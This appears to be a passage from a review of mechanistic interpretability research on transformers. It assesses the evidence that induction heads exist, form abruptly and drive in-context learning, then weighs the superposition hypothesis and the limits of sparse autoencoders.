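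The changes in individual predictions fit the mechanism. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models became much better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times, during the transition. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to move the transition. In their "smeared key" models, each token's key mixes its own key with the previous token's in a learned proportion, so an earlier head isn't needed to supply information about the previous token. As predicted if the transition depends on induction heads, one-layer models now went through it, and two-layer models went through it earlier.

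They drew on six arguments for the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning, and rated each for three kinds of model:

| Argument | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads form when in-context learning improves | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changing the architecture moves both together | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Ablating the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong | Medium | No data |
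| Some of the heads also do more abstract tasks | Not rated | Not rated | Plausibility |
| The mechanism could extend to abstract patterns | Weak | Not rated | Not rated |
| Large models resemble small ones | Not rated | Not rated | Analogy |

They rated the evidence that induction heads produce some in-context learning higher. For that claim, they rated the ablations strong in small models with MLPs as well, and the argument from the mechanism strong for small models and medium for large ones.

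The paper's title and summary combine three claims: induction heads exist, they form abruptly, and they produce most in-context learning. Each claim could be true without the next, and later work has treated the three very differently.

### Whether the heads exist

The evidence that induction heads exist is very good. Two outside researchers reported replications alongside the original paper. One of them, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that his group reliably found the heads in two-layer attention-only transformers. The group replaced each head's attention with an idealized version and measured how much this recovered of the loss difference between the intact and ablated head. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99 percent. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and to the first token recovered about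 65 percent, and adding matches on pairs of preceding tokens recovered another 10 percent. The simple rule therefore describes most, but not all, of what these induction heads contribute.

The other replicator, Tom Lieberum, used the behavioural definition to look for the heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two publicly available families of language models. He found likely induction heads in both, mostly from the middle layers onward.

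Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer to give the label for an item after reading a list of items and labels. They found from the parameters that the first layer attended to the previous position, the second attended to the token whose predecessor matched the current token, and the last step output that token. Parameters are a different kind of evidence from attention scores, although the network and the task were very simple.

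The heads could still be an artifact if the procedure found whatever pattern researchers looked for. Sabry and Belz (2025) help to rule this out in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, in some cases mixed with short sequences of random tokens followed by the same tokens in reverse order. They then used a score like the one for induction to look for heads that copy backwards. The highest backward score in any model was about 0.04, even though some models had trained on reversed sequences. The highest forward scores were close to 1 in the two smaller sizes. Transformers therefore don't contain a strong head for every copying pattern researchers can define.

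### Whether they form abruptly

The best evidence that induction heads form abruptly comes from the small models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Olsson and colleagues saved these models about every 50 million tokens, but saved the larger ones only each time the number of training steps doubled. The four smallest of the larger models each have only one saved version between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, at about 4.3 billion, so gradual formation across that window would look much the same as abrupt formation.

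Some of the agreement between models could also come from shared conditions. Models that used the same dataset were trained on the same text in the same order. The learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update, rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, overlapping with the period when the small models went through the transition. But the one-layer models had the same text and schedule and did not go through the transition, so those conditions alone cannot cause it. Olsson and colleagues also trained a set of small models only on books and saw the same transition.

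The abrupt formation of induction heads depends on the training text containing a lot of repetition. Şahin and colleagues tested this with the model they trained without counting its loss on tokens it could predict by copying, which made up 31.7 percent of the training tokens. In an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters, 12 of the 128 heads suddenly reached induction scores above 0.8 early in training, and the scores then declined. In the model trained without that loss, one head passed 0.8, and it took about 1,800 steps to develop. Six of that model's ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model.

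To check whether leaving out nearly a third of the tokens had slowed training in general, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model, leaving out the same number of tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, this model completed repeated random sequences 93.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for the ordinary model and 13.3 percent for the model trained without the copying signal. The difference therefore came from the choice of tokens left out rather than their number.

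According to Şahin and colleagues, Wang and Murfet (2026) found a similar dependence in a language model with 3 million parameters, where giving some tokens more or less weight in training could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads. So induction heads form abruptly in transformers trained in the usual way on ordinary text, but not in transformers in general.

Muşat and colleagues derive the timing mathematically for a simplified transformer. They assume that all parameters start at zero, that each update uses the whole distribution of data, and that no direction in the data is special. Under these assumptions, training can change the network in only 19 independent ways, which they call pseudo-parameters, however many parameters it has. In experiments, only three of the 19 grew to a substantial size, and together these three form an induction head. One makes each label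 attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the right label, and the third outputs that label.

When Muşat and colleagues let only these three change, the loss fell in nearly the same way and slightly sooner, so the induction head could form without changes to the other 16. They also prove that the three always emerge in a fixed order and that the time the head takes to form grows with the square of the context length. Doubling a long context should therefore make it take about four times as long.

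This may explain why induction heads appear after a delay, but it doesn't yet explain the window in language models, because real networks start from random parameters and learn many other things at the same time. Random starting parameters may favour particular heads. Şahin and colleagues took an early layer's output, which included marks for previous tokens, from a partly trained model and put it into an untrained copy. The highest induction score in the later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the three heads that then scored highest were also among the top five in the finished model.

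A model can also have more induction heads than formed separately during training. Kapl and colleagues trained a "grown" model, which started with four layers and repeatedly gained copies of its middle layers until it had 36. Its twelve strongest induction heads all descended from four heads in the original four-layer network, and two of those four accounted for ten of the twelve. Those ten heads therefore came from two abrupt formations, which the training method copied.

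### Whether they produce most in-context learning

The claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning is much harder to establish. Olsson and colleagues note that over 75 percent of the final in-context learning score appears during the transition. But induction heads could form during this improvement without causing it. For example, the model might be learning then to combine heads in different layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible.

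The score also stays at about 0.4 for the rest of training, while the loss at token 50 continues to fall. Keeping the same gap from a lower starting loss is probably harder, so mechanisms that form later in training may contribute to it. Induction heads could account for most of the score at the transition and much less of it in the finished model.

In the small attention-only models, ablation showed that almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads. Results for individual heads were less consistent in the small models with MLPs. In one six-layer model, ablating one induction head changed the score in the opposite direction from ablating the others. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their larger models because the compute required grows faster than model size.

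"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives examples of individual heads in a 13-billion-parameter model. One head that passed the paper's test for induction also attended to the matching word when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "July bird: 0" and "gray strawberry: 3". The number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit, and the head gave about 65 percent of its attention to earlier lines with the same combination. These heads can apparently match things that are similar rather than identical, but a few chosen examples can't show how often this happens or how much it contributes to in-context learning.

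Later researchers disabled induction heads in larger models and measured task accuracy. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), Crosbie and Shutova gave models worked examples of abstract pattern tasks and ordinary language tasks. According to Sabry and Belz, the study's main result was that disabling a small fraction of the heads with the highest induction scores reduced the benefit of the examples on both kinds of task, by up to about 32 percent on the pattern tasks.

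Crosbie and Shutova then blocked only the heads' induction attention pattern. Performance fell about as much as when they disabled the whole heads, or more. This is good evidence that the heads help because of the attention pattern that defines them, rather than some other function. The result supports the claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but a loss of up to 32 percent does not show that they produce most of it.

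Ablating induction heads can have a much larger effect on a task that closely resembles repeating a sequence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on sequences of artificial tokens whose structure they had to learn from the input. With all the induction heads disabled, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion parameters did better than chance but much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. These models needed induction heads for this task, but they may not need them as much for translation or answering questions.

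### Function-vector heads

On tasks with worked examples, function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task, seem to matter more than induction heads. Given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model can't copy the answer, because Cairo doesn't appear in the prompt. It has to infer from the examples that the task is naming capitals and then retrieve the answer from its parameters.

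To find function-vector heads, researchers shuffle the labels in the examples so that the prompt no longer shows a consistent task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts for that task. The more this raises the probability of the right answer, the higher the head's function-vector score.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads. The two sets overlap little, and function-vector heads tend to be in slightly deeper layers. But heads of each kind also score fairly high on the measure used to identify the other. Researchers who disable the heads with the highest induction scores may therefore disable some function-vector heads too, and attribute the damage to the wrong mechanism.

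To account for the overlap between function-vector heads and induction heads, Yin and Steinhardt left out any heads in the top 2 percent by induction score when they disabled function-vector heads, and they applied the corresponding rule when they disabled induction heads. They found that accuracy on tasks with worked examples depended mainly on function-vector heads. Several other studies compare induction heads only with randomly chosen heads, which doesn't control for the overlap.

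Kapl and colleagues repeated this comparison in 2026 on their ordinary, looped and grown models, each with about 3 billion parameters. They disabled between 1 and 20 percent of the heads by replacing their outputs with average values. In all three models, disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy across 19 tasks more than disabling induction heads did, while disabling induction heads reduced the in-context learning score more. When a large enough share of the heads was disabled, the grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the ordinary model did, even though all three had trained on the same text in the same order.

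They also disabled 9 percent of the heads and measured the increase in loss at each position in texts of 4,096 tokens. After the first few tokens, disabling function-vector heads raised loss more than disabling induction heads early in the text, and its effect then stayed roughly level. The effect of disabling induction heads grew with position, which makes sense because a longer text contains more earlier sequences to match. It eventually became the larger of the two in the grown and looped models, but in the ordinary model disabling function-vector heads had the larger effect throughout.

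The in-context learning score doesn't change when loss rises equally at the two token positions it compares, so it excludes most of the damage from disabling function-vector heads. Induction heads can therefore look more important by this score even when predictions at token 500 depend more on function-vector heads. Early support for the claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning relied heavily on this score.

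Induction heads may still matter indirectly. Kapl and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt's finding that many function-vector heads behave like induction heads earlier in training. Ablating heads in a trained model can't show whether the model needed induction heads to develop function-vector heads.

The experiment by Şahin and colleagues is better suited to that question because they reduced copying from the start of training. Their model still developed function-vector heads, and these were still important for tasks that copying cannot solve. It also became able to do those tasks at about the same time as the ordinary model. On examples that did not contain the right answer, the model trained without the copying signal got 22.1 percent right, 7 percentage points more than the ordinary model. A comparison of models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

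This result is strong evidence against the idea that induction heads must form abruptly before other kinds of in-context learning can develop. It is weaker evidence that the altered training improves those other kinds. The altered training made the model less likely to repeat text, so removing repeated answers from the examples may have helped that model and taken an advantage away from the ordinary one. When repeated answers were left in, the two models had almost equal accuracy. The altered training also reduced the number and strength of induction heads without eliminating them, so a few weak ones might be enough for other kinds of in-context learning to develop.

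### High scores and useful heads

Researchers can also try to increase induction. Sabry and Belz added sequences of 20 random tokens, each followed by an exact repetition, to the training text of some of their models. At first, they inserted a repeated sequence before each piece of ordinary text with a probability of one half, then gradually reduced that probability to zero. All models of a given size used the same amount of computation.

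At the two smaller sizes, strong induction heads appeared in earlier layers than in models trained only on ordinary text. But accuracy on tasks with worked examples did not consistently improve. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on ordinary text did best on a set of 19 short tasks, such as choosing an item from a list.

Sabry and Belz then disabled the 2 percent of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores and, separately, the same number of random heads. Accuracy on the 19 tasks changed as follows:

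| Parameters | Ordinary text: induction heads disabled | Ordinary text: random heads disabled | Added repetitions: induction heads disabled | Added repetitions: random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Disabling induction heads always did more harm than disabling random ones, which supports the claim that they contribute to in-context learning. Sabry and Belz also conclude that models trained on ordinary text depend more on induction heads than models trained on text with added repetitions, but the table supports this less well. For models with 0.5 billion parameters, disabling induction heads did more harm than disabling random heads by 10.4 points with ordinary text and 14.1 points with added repetitions, which is the opposite of what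 they conclude. In the smallest model, disabling random heads raised accuracy by 17 percent, so some of these effects may be mostly noise.

Their more general point, that a high induction score doesn't show that a model needs the head, is better supported. The highest scores were near 1 in the two smaller model sizes and well below 0.5 in the 1-billion-parameter size. Yet among the models trained on ordinary text, disabling the highest-scoring heads hurt the largest model more than the one half its size.

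With the function-vector results, this supports a much narrower claim than the original. Induction heads produce most of the in-context learning score in small attention-only models, and they help larger models predict later tokens and do some tasks. Nobody has shown that they produce most in-context learning in large language models, and for tasks with worked examples, the evidence now favours function-vector heads.

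### Finding the heads without the circuits vocabulary

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads with the help of a theory for taking transformers apart. They treated each token's list of numbers as a shared channel that heads read from and write to, and they split each head into two circuits, one that determines where it attends and one that determines what it copies. In small attention-only models, they could recognize an induction head from its parameters by testing whether the matrices for these circuits had the mathematical properties needed for matching and copying.

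Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens because they needed a test that would also work in models with MLPs, where the parameters are much harder to interpret. In small attention-only models, the results of this test agreed well with their analysis of the parameters.

Someone who rejected the circuits vocabulary could still compute the induction score and test the high-scoring heads, because neither requires a theory of what the heads represent or how they read and write information. The score requires only the attention weights, which every transformer calculates, and a rule for deciding which weights to average. To test the heads, one could disable them, or block only the attention pattern, and measure how much worse the model becomes at completing repeated sequences.

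Some of the relevant observations did not depend on the theory. In 2019, before Elhage and colleagues published their framework, other researchers had reported heads that attend to the previous token. The bump in the loss curve is also visible without examining any heads. The circuits vocabulary motivated the search for induction heads and gave researchers terms to describe what they found, but a theory can do both without explaining the data.

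Other measurements depend more on the vocabulary. To measure copying, Olsson and colleagues calculated how a head's output would change the final probabilities if it went straight to the end of the network. This is a good measure only if later layers don't alter the output much. The translation head had a copying score of only 0.20, although it attended to the right words, and Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process its output. In their ablations of small models, they also held all attention patterns fixed while removing what a head copied, which assumes the two can be separated. A sceptic could replace both procedures by disabling the whole head and measuring the model's predictions.

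Studying single heads also assumes that copying is concentrated in individual heads. A model could spread copying across many heads, so that none scored highly and disabling any one of them had little effect. Sabry and Belz suggest this as a possible reason for the low scores in their largest models. A researcher who tested heads one at a time might conclude that such a model had no copying mechanism, even though it completed repeated sequences well.

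The induction score also can't show which mechanism produces the attention pattern. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a mechanism that uses positions instead of marks for previous tokens. On A B C A B, an earlier head attends from the second B to the first and copies its position, 2. A later head then attends one place further on, to C at position 3. Both mechanisms would give the same induction score, but disabling the previous-token head should break the pattern only in a model that uses its marks, so researchers can test for the mechanism separately. Defining induction heads by their attention and copying, rather than by those marks, includes both versions.

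## Signs that networks represent more features than they have dimensions

Most of a transformer's parameters are in its MLPs, which are made up of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and, roughly speaking, passes the result on only if it is positive. Some neurons respond to one recognizable property of the input, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several properties that seem unrelated. This makes the network much harder to understand.

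*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page). It also mentions a neuron in an image classifier that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers can find such neurons without a theory of representation by running many inputs through the network and looking at the ones that activate a neuron most.

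Calling those inputs "unrelated" is a judgement, though. *mech interp lacks good paradigms* gives the example of entropy, which rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. Someone without the concept might call this quantity polysemantic. Some neurons called polysemantic may likewise respond to a single property that nobody has named, although it is hard to see what property Korean text and HTTP requests would share.

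Researchers have also found meaningful directions. The activities of 512 neurons form a list of 512 numbers, or a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of activity across the neurons. When words are represented as lists of numbers, for instance, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen". Researchers have since extracted far more directions than a layer has neurons. Many of these seem to correspond to one property each, and only a few are active on any given token.

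The superposition hypothesis explains both findings. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features, or properties of the input, than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. There are too many directions for all of them to be at right angles, so they overlap, and each neuron takes part in several of them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) present this as one explanation of polysemantic neurons, which they list separately as an observation. The extracted directions are harder to classify as a separate observation, because the usual method of extracting them relies on the hypothesis.

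### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a small network whose features they had chosen themselves. The input *x* is a list of numbers, each of which counts as one feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies *x* by a matrix *W* to compress it into a shorter list, then tries to reconstruct it:

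output = ReLU(*W*<sup>T</sup>*Wx* + *b*).

Each column of *W* is the direction that represents one feature. *W*<sup>T</sup> is the transpose of *W* (its rows and columns swapped), *b* is a list of constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between output and input, giving more weight to features the researchers designated as more important.

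With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features as they became sparser. When the features were always active, it gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and did not store the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

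Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If every direction has length 1, multiplying by *W*<sup>T</sup>*W* adds the cosine of the angle between two features to one feature's output when the other is active with value 1. The cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31 and that of 144 degrees is −0.81. With a bias of −0.31, the results are:

| Feature | Only 1 active: before bias | Only 1 active: output | 1 and 3 active: before bias | 1 and 3 active: output |
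|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0°) | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 (72°) | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 (144°) | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 (216°) | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 (288°) | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When feature 1 is active alone, it leaks 0.31 into each neighbour. The bias removes the leak but also reduces feature 1 to 0.69. Making every direction about 20 percent longer and changing the bias to −0.45 would restore it to 1. Large weights combined with negative biases are therefore a sign of superposition in this model.

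When features 1 and 3 are active together, the output wrongly shows feature 2 as active and misses both 1 and 3. The output is correct for neighbouring pairs but fails in this way for the other five of the ten possible pairs. At 90 percent sparsity, two or more features are active on only about 8 percent of inputs. At 50 percent sparsity, that would rise to 81 percent, and the errors would outweigh the benefit of storing extra features.

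ReLU is essential to this result. Without it, Elhage and colleagues describe training as minimizing approximately

Σ *I<sub>i</sub>*(1 − |*W<sub>i</sub>*|²)² + Σ *I<sub>j</sub>*(*W<sub>i</sub>* · *W<sub>j</sub>*)²,

where *I* is a feature's importance, *W<sub>i</sub>* is the direction for feature *i*, and the second sum covers pairs of different features. The first sum penalizes features that the network leaves out, and the second penalizes every overlap, so storing more features than dimensions never pays. With ReLU, a negative overlap costs nothing when only one feature is active, and a negative bias can cancel a small positive one.

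Larger networks have room for many more features because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that superposition suits rare features best, and that frequent or safety-critical features may need directions with less interference.

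The toy model shows that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are sparse, but not that language models use it. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of the result carries over to real networks, and they suspect that the neat geometry is partly specific to the toy model. Nobody has a list of a language model's features to compare with its output, either.

### Evidence from language models

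Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for superposition by training probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a network's internal activity. They limited each probe to a few neurons and varied how many it could use. If one neuron is enough to predict a property, that property may have its own neuron, but if it takes several, the property is probably spread across them. They tested over 100 properties in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

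In early layers, small combinations of polysemantic neurons represented many of these properties. For example, the network could identify the phrase "social security" from several neurons that each responded to many other phrases. In middle layers, some properties, such as whether the text was Python code, seemed to have a dedicated neuron. Gurnee and colleagues also looked for large weights with negative biases, a sign of superposition, and concluded that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest.

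These results don't depend on a sparse autoencoder, but they do depend on the properties the researchers chose. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe for politicians may be detecting political content in general. They also tested only 100 properties, far fewer than the number of neurons in any of these models, so they did not count more features than dimensions. They inferred a shortage of neurons because a language model could usefully recognize many more phrases than it has neurons. That inference is plausible, but it is based on what would be useful to the model.

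Bricken and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract directions from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained the autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activity, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. They studied one dictionary of 4,096 directions closely and argued that the typical direction was interpretable and that together the directions explained a substantial part of what the layer did. Several directions had specific effects on the model's predictions and did not correspond to any single neuron.

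The effects on predictions are the best part of this evidence. The autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct the neurons' activity, without information about what that activity does later in the network. If a direction is active on one kind of text and also raises the probability of tokens that suit it, the training method did not require that match.

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model, in 2024, and another group applied it to GPT-4. These results show that the method can produce interpretable directions in much larger models, but not how many features those models have, because researchers choose the dictionary size before training.

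A language model's vocabulary is a simpler case of more directions than dimensions. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers. Vocabularies commonly contain tens of thousands of tokens or more, while the lists contain hundreds or a few thousand numbers. Each position holds only one token, so two tokens are never active there together. If being the token "lion" counts as a feature, language models certainly represent more features than they have dimensions, but this follows from their design. The disputed claim is about properties that a model learns to compute from its input.

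### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

A sparse autoencoder turns a list of activities *x* into a much longer list *z*, in which most numbers are zero, then reconstructs *x* by adding up fixed directions in the proportions given by *z*. In the standard version, training minimizes

|*x* − reconstruction|² + λ Σ|*z<sub>j</sub>*|,

where a larger λ puts more pressure on the numbers in *z* to be zero. Other versions limit the number of active directions directly.

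This method assumes that the network's activity is a sum of directions, few of which are active at once. These assumptions are also the main claims of the superposition hypothesis, and researchers set the maximum number of directions, so the number that an autoencoder returns is weak evidence for the hypothesis. Stronger evidence has to come from how well the directions reconstruct the activity, whether people can interpret them, and what happens when researchers change them. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of success but did not find a satisfactory one.

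*Methodological disaster zone* points out that even a perfect reconstruction at a fixed level of sparsity does not determine a unique set of features. To test how much this matters, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activity in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, each a random direction, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

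When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds reconstructed about two thirds of the variance in the activity but recovered almost none of the features. One found a close match for only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent. When some features were much more common than others, as is probably true in language, reconstruction was slightly better, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

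This experiment had superposition built in, so the failures don't count against the hypothesis. They show that a researcher can reconstruct the activity of a network with superposition fairly well and still get the wrong list of features. Defenders can point to the success of TopK, and to easier artificial tests in which standard autoencoders recovered nearly all the planted features once λ was set correctly. But in a language model, researchers can't check whether λ is set correctly, because they don't know the true features.

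### Autoencoders on random networks

A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so directions extracted from it can't be learned features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies of the same models. A separate language model wrote a description of the text that activated each direction. Researchers score a description by testing whether a language model can use it to tell which of the marked tokens activated the direction.

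In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random list of numbers every time it appeared, so the overlap was not because everything scored well. High scores therefore don't show that the directions are features the model learned.

Defenders can reasonably reply, as Heap and colleagues do themselves, that autoencoders may still find more in trained models than in random ones. Most directions in the random networks responded to only one or a few tokens. In trained networks, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract properties. The interpretability scores did not capture this difference. Defenders can also point to Bricken and colleagues, whose scores did differ between a trained one-layer model and a random one.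 Heap and colleagues likewise found a clearer gap in small models than in large ones.

The other reply is that a random transformer is a poor example of a network without superposition, because its vocabulary has more tokens than it has dimensions. If an input vector is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by any matrix gives a sum of the same number of new directions, so random layers can preserve this structure. Heap and colleagues show in small experiments that random networks may even make their input sparser. An autoencoder that finds directions for single tokens in a random transformer may therefore be detecting real structure.

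This reply makes it less likely that the directions are artifacts, but it also makes them weaker evidence for the usual explanation. Elhage and colleagues attribute superposition to training, in which the benefit of representing another feature outweighs the interference it causes. A random network has not been trained, so this tradeoff has not shaped it. Researchers who want to support the explanation need to show what training adds, and most of the standard scores don't measure this.

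Korznikov and colleagues also made the autoencoder itself partly random. They worked with an open model of 2 billion parameters and a dictionary of 73,728 directions. In one version they fixed the directions at random values, in another they fixed the patterns that activate them, and in a third they let the directions move only a limited distance from random starting points. They report these typical scores:

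| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting known properties from a few directions | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing specific facts in the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row matters most, because the effects of changing a direction were supposed to be a stronger test than the ease of describing it. But the limited-movement version is less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues kept each direction's cosine with its starting point at 0.8 or above, which still allows a cosine of 0.6 with an unrelated feature. Two random directions in a space with over 2,000 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.02, so the limit leaves a lot of room to learn. The result is good evidence that passing these tests doesn't validate a set of directions, but weaker evidence that the fully trained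 autoencoder learned little.

### Different seeds and absorbed features

If a network has one true set of features and an autoencoder finds it, a second autoencoder with a different random seed should find it too. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by training pairs of autoencoders on the same activity in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched each direction in one autoencoder to its closest counterpart in the other, and counted the pair as shared if the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and so did the patterns that activate them.

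In a model with 160 million parameters, the two autoencoders shared 42 percent of their 32,768 directions. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 directions, they shared only 30 percent. With nine seeds on the smaller model, about 35 percent of the directions in one autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

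The list of features therefore depends heavily on an arbitrary detail of the procedure, which is a reason to suspect an artifact. But the result may partly reflect the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with an older type that uses the λ penalty. Earlier studies of that type, with smaller dictionaries, found over 90 percent agreement on GPT-2. Longer training also increased agreement.

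Defenders can also argue that a model has far more features than any dictionary can hold, so two autoencoders may find different parts of the same true set. This would explain why so many unshared directions are interpretable. But larger dictionaries should eventually agree more as they approach covering the whole set, and Paulo and Belrose found that they agreed less. Perhaps small dictionaries all contain the same common features, and larger ones differ in which rare features they add. That would fit the experiment with planted features, but agreement should then rise again in large enough dictionaries, and Paulo and Belrose saw no sign of this.

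They conclude that a set of directions is a useful way to divide up a network's activity but not a complete list of the features the network uses. Bricken and colleagues had declined to say whether models are composed of features or features are just a convenient description. But they thought that finding similar features in different models suggested that features have some existence beyond any one model. The two results are compatible if only some features are stable.

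A different problem, called feature absorption, arises because training favors sparsity, meaning that few directions are active at once. An autoencoder may have one direction for words starting with L and another for the word "lion". Using only one on "lion" is sparser than using both, so training can build the first-letter information into the "lion" direction and leave the general one inactive on that word. A researcher who used the general direction to detect words starting with L would then miss "lion", although the language model itself may represent the word's first letter.

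Defenders treat absorption as a fault in the training objective that better designs may correct. This is reasonable, because the objective rewards sparsity whether or not the network's own representation is sparse. Sparsity is therefore not a reliable guide to the features the network uses. Absorption probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement between seeds, since Paulo and Belrose found that disagreement and absorption changed in opposite directions as sparsity and training time varied.

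### Features that are not single directions

Joshua Engels and colleagues argued in 2024 that some features in language models need more than one dimension. The circles in the networks that learned modular addition show simply how this could happen. A circle takes two dimensions, and you can't determine a number's position on it from a single direction. An autoencoder could cover the circle with several directions, each active for a range of numbers, and researchers might count these as several features even though the network uses one circular representation.

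Defenders of the hypothesis that features are directions can cite an earlier case in which an apparent exception disappeared. According to Bricken and colleagues, Li and colleagues found features that did not seem to be directions, and Neel Nanda then found another interpretation in which they were. Elhage and colleagues also say that many non-linear representations can be treated as linear if researchers choose more unusual features. This defense is too easy unless the new description can fail a test, because researchers learn very little about networks from the hypothesis if they answer every exception by choosing new features. For example, they could check whether changing activity along the proposed direction alters the model's predictions in the expected way.

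### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

Polysemantic neurons can also occur when a network has enough dimensions to represent its features without superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features, *p* and *q*. If one neuron computes *p* + *q* and the other *p* − *q*, both respond to both features, but the next layer can recover each feature exactly by adding or subtracting the neurons' outputs.

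*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports Victor Lecomte and colleagues' finding that polysemantic neurons can arise incidentally from noise or from a training penalty that favours sparse activity. Bricken and colleagues found another cause when they tried to build models without superposition. Neurons remained polysemantic even in models where only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out.

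They explain this with a single neuron that can only be on or off. The input has one of four equally common properties, A, B, C or D, and each determines a different next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and responds to both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, but its average loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

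Heap and colleagues answer this kind of objection by distinguishing polysemanticity, a property of a single neuron, from superposition, which concerns how many features a whole layer represents. Incidental polysemanticity therefore doesn't show that superposition is absent. They are right, but this distinction removes one of the original reasons for believing in superposition, because a neuron that responds to cats and cars no longer indicates that the network ran out of dimensions. The observation about the neuron holds whichever explanation is right, and researchers who doubt superposition still have to account for it.

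### Sharkey's argument about paradigms

Some researchers think disagreements like these show that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, has no paradigm yet. In the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's account, a paradigm is a field's shared concepts, methods and standards. Scientists use it to solve problems until results it can't accommodate, called anomalies, build up into a crisis and a new paradigm replaces it. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that the field has always had a paradigm. It inherited the idea that networks represent things, along with methods such as ablation, from computational neuroscience and earlier research on artificial networks.

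Sharkey divides the field's history into waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers studied individual neurons. Polysemantic neurons became the anomaly that caused a crisis. The second wave began in 2022 with work on superposition, and sparse autoencoders became its main tool. In his view, a new crisis began around 2025.

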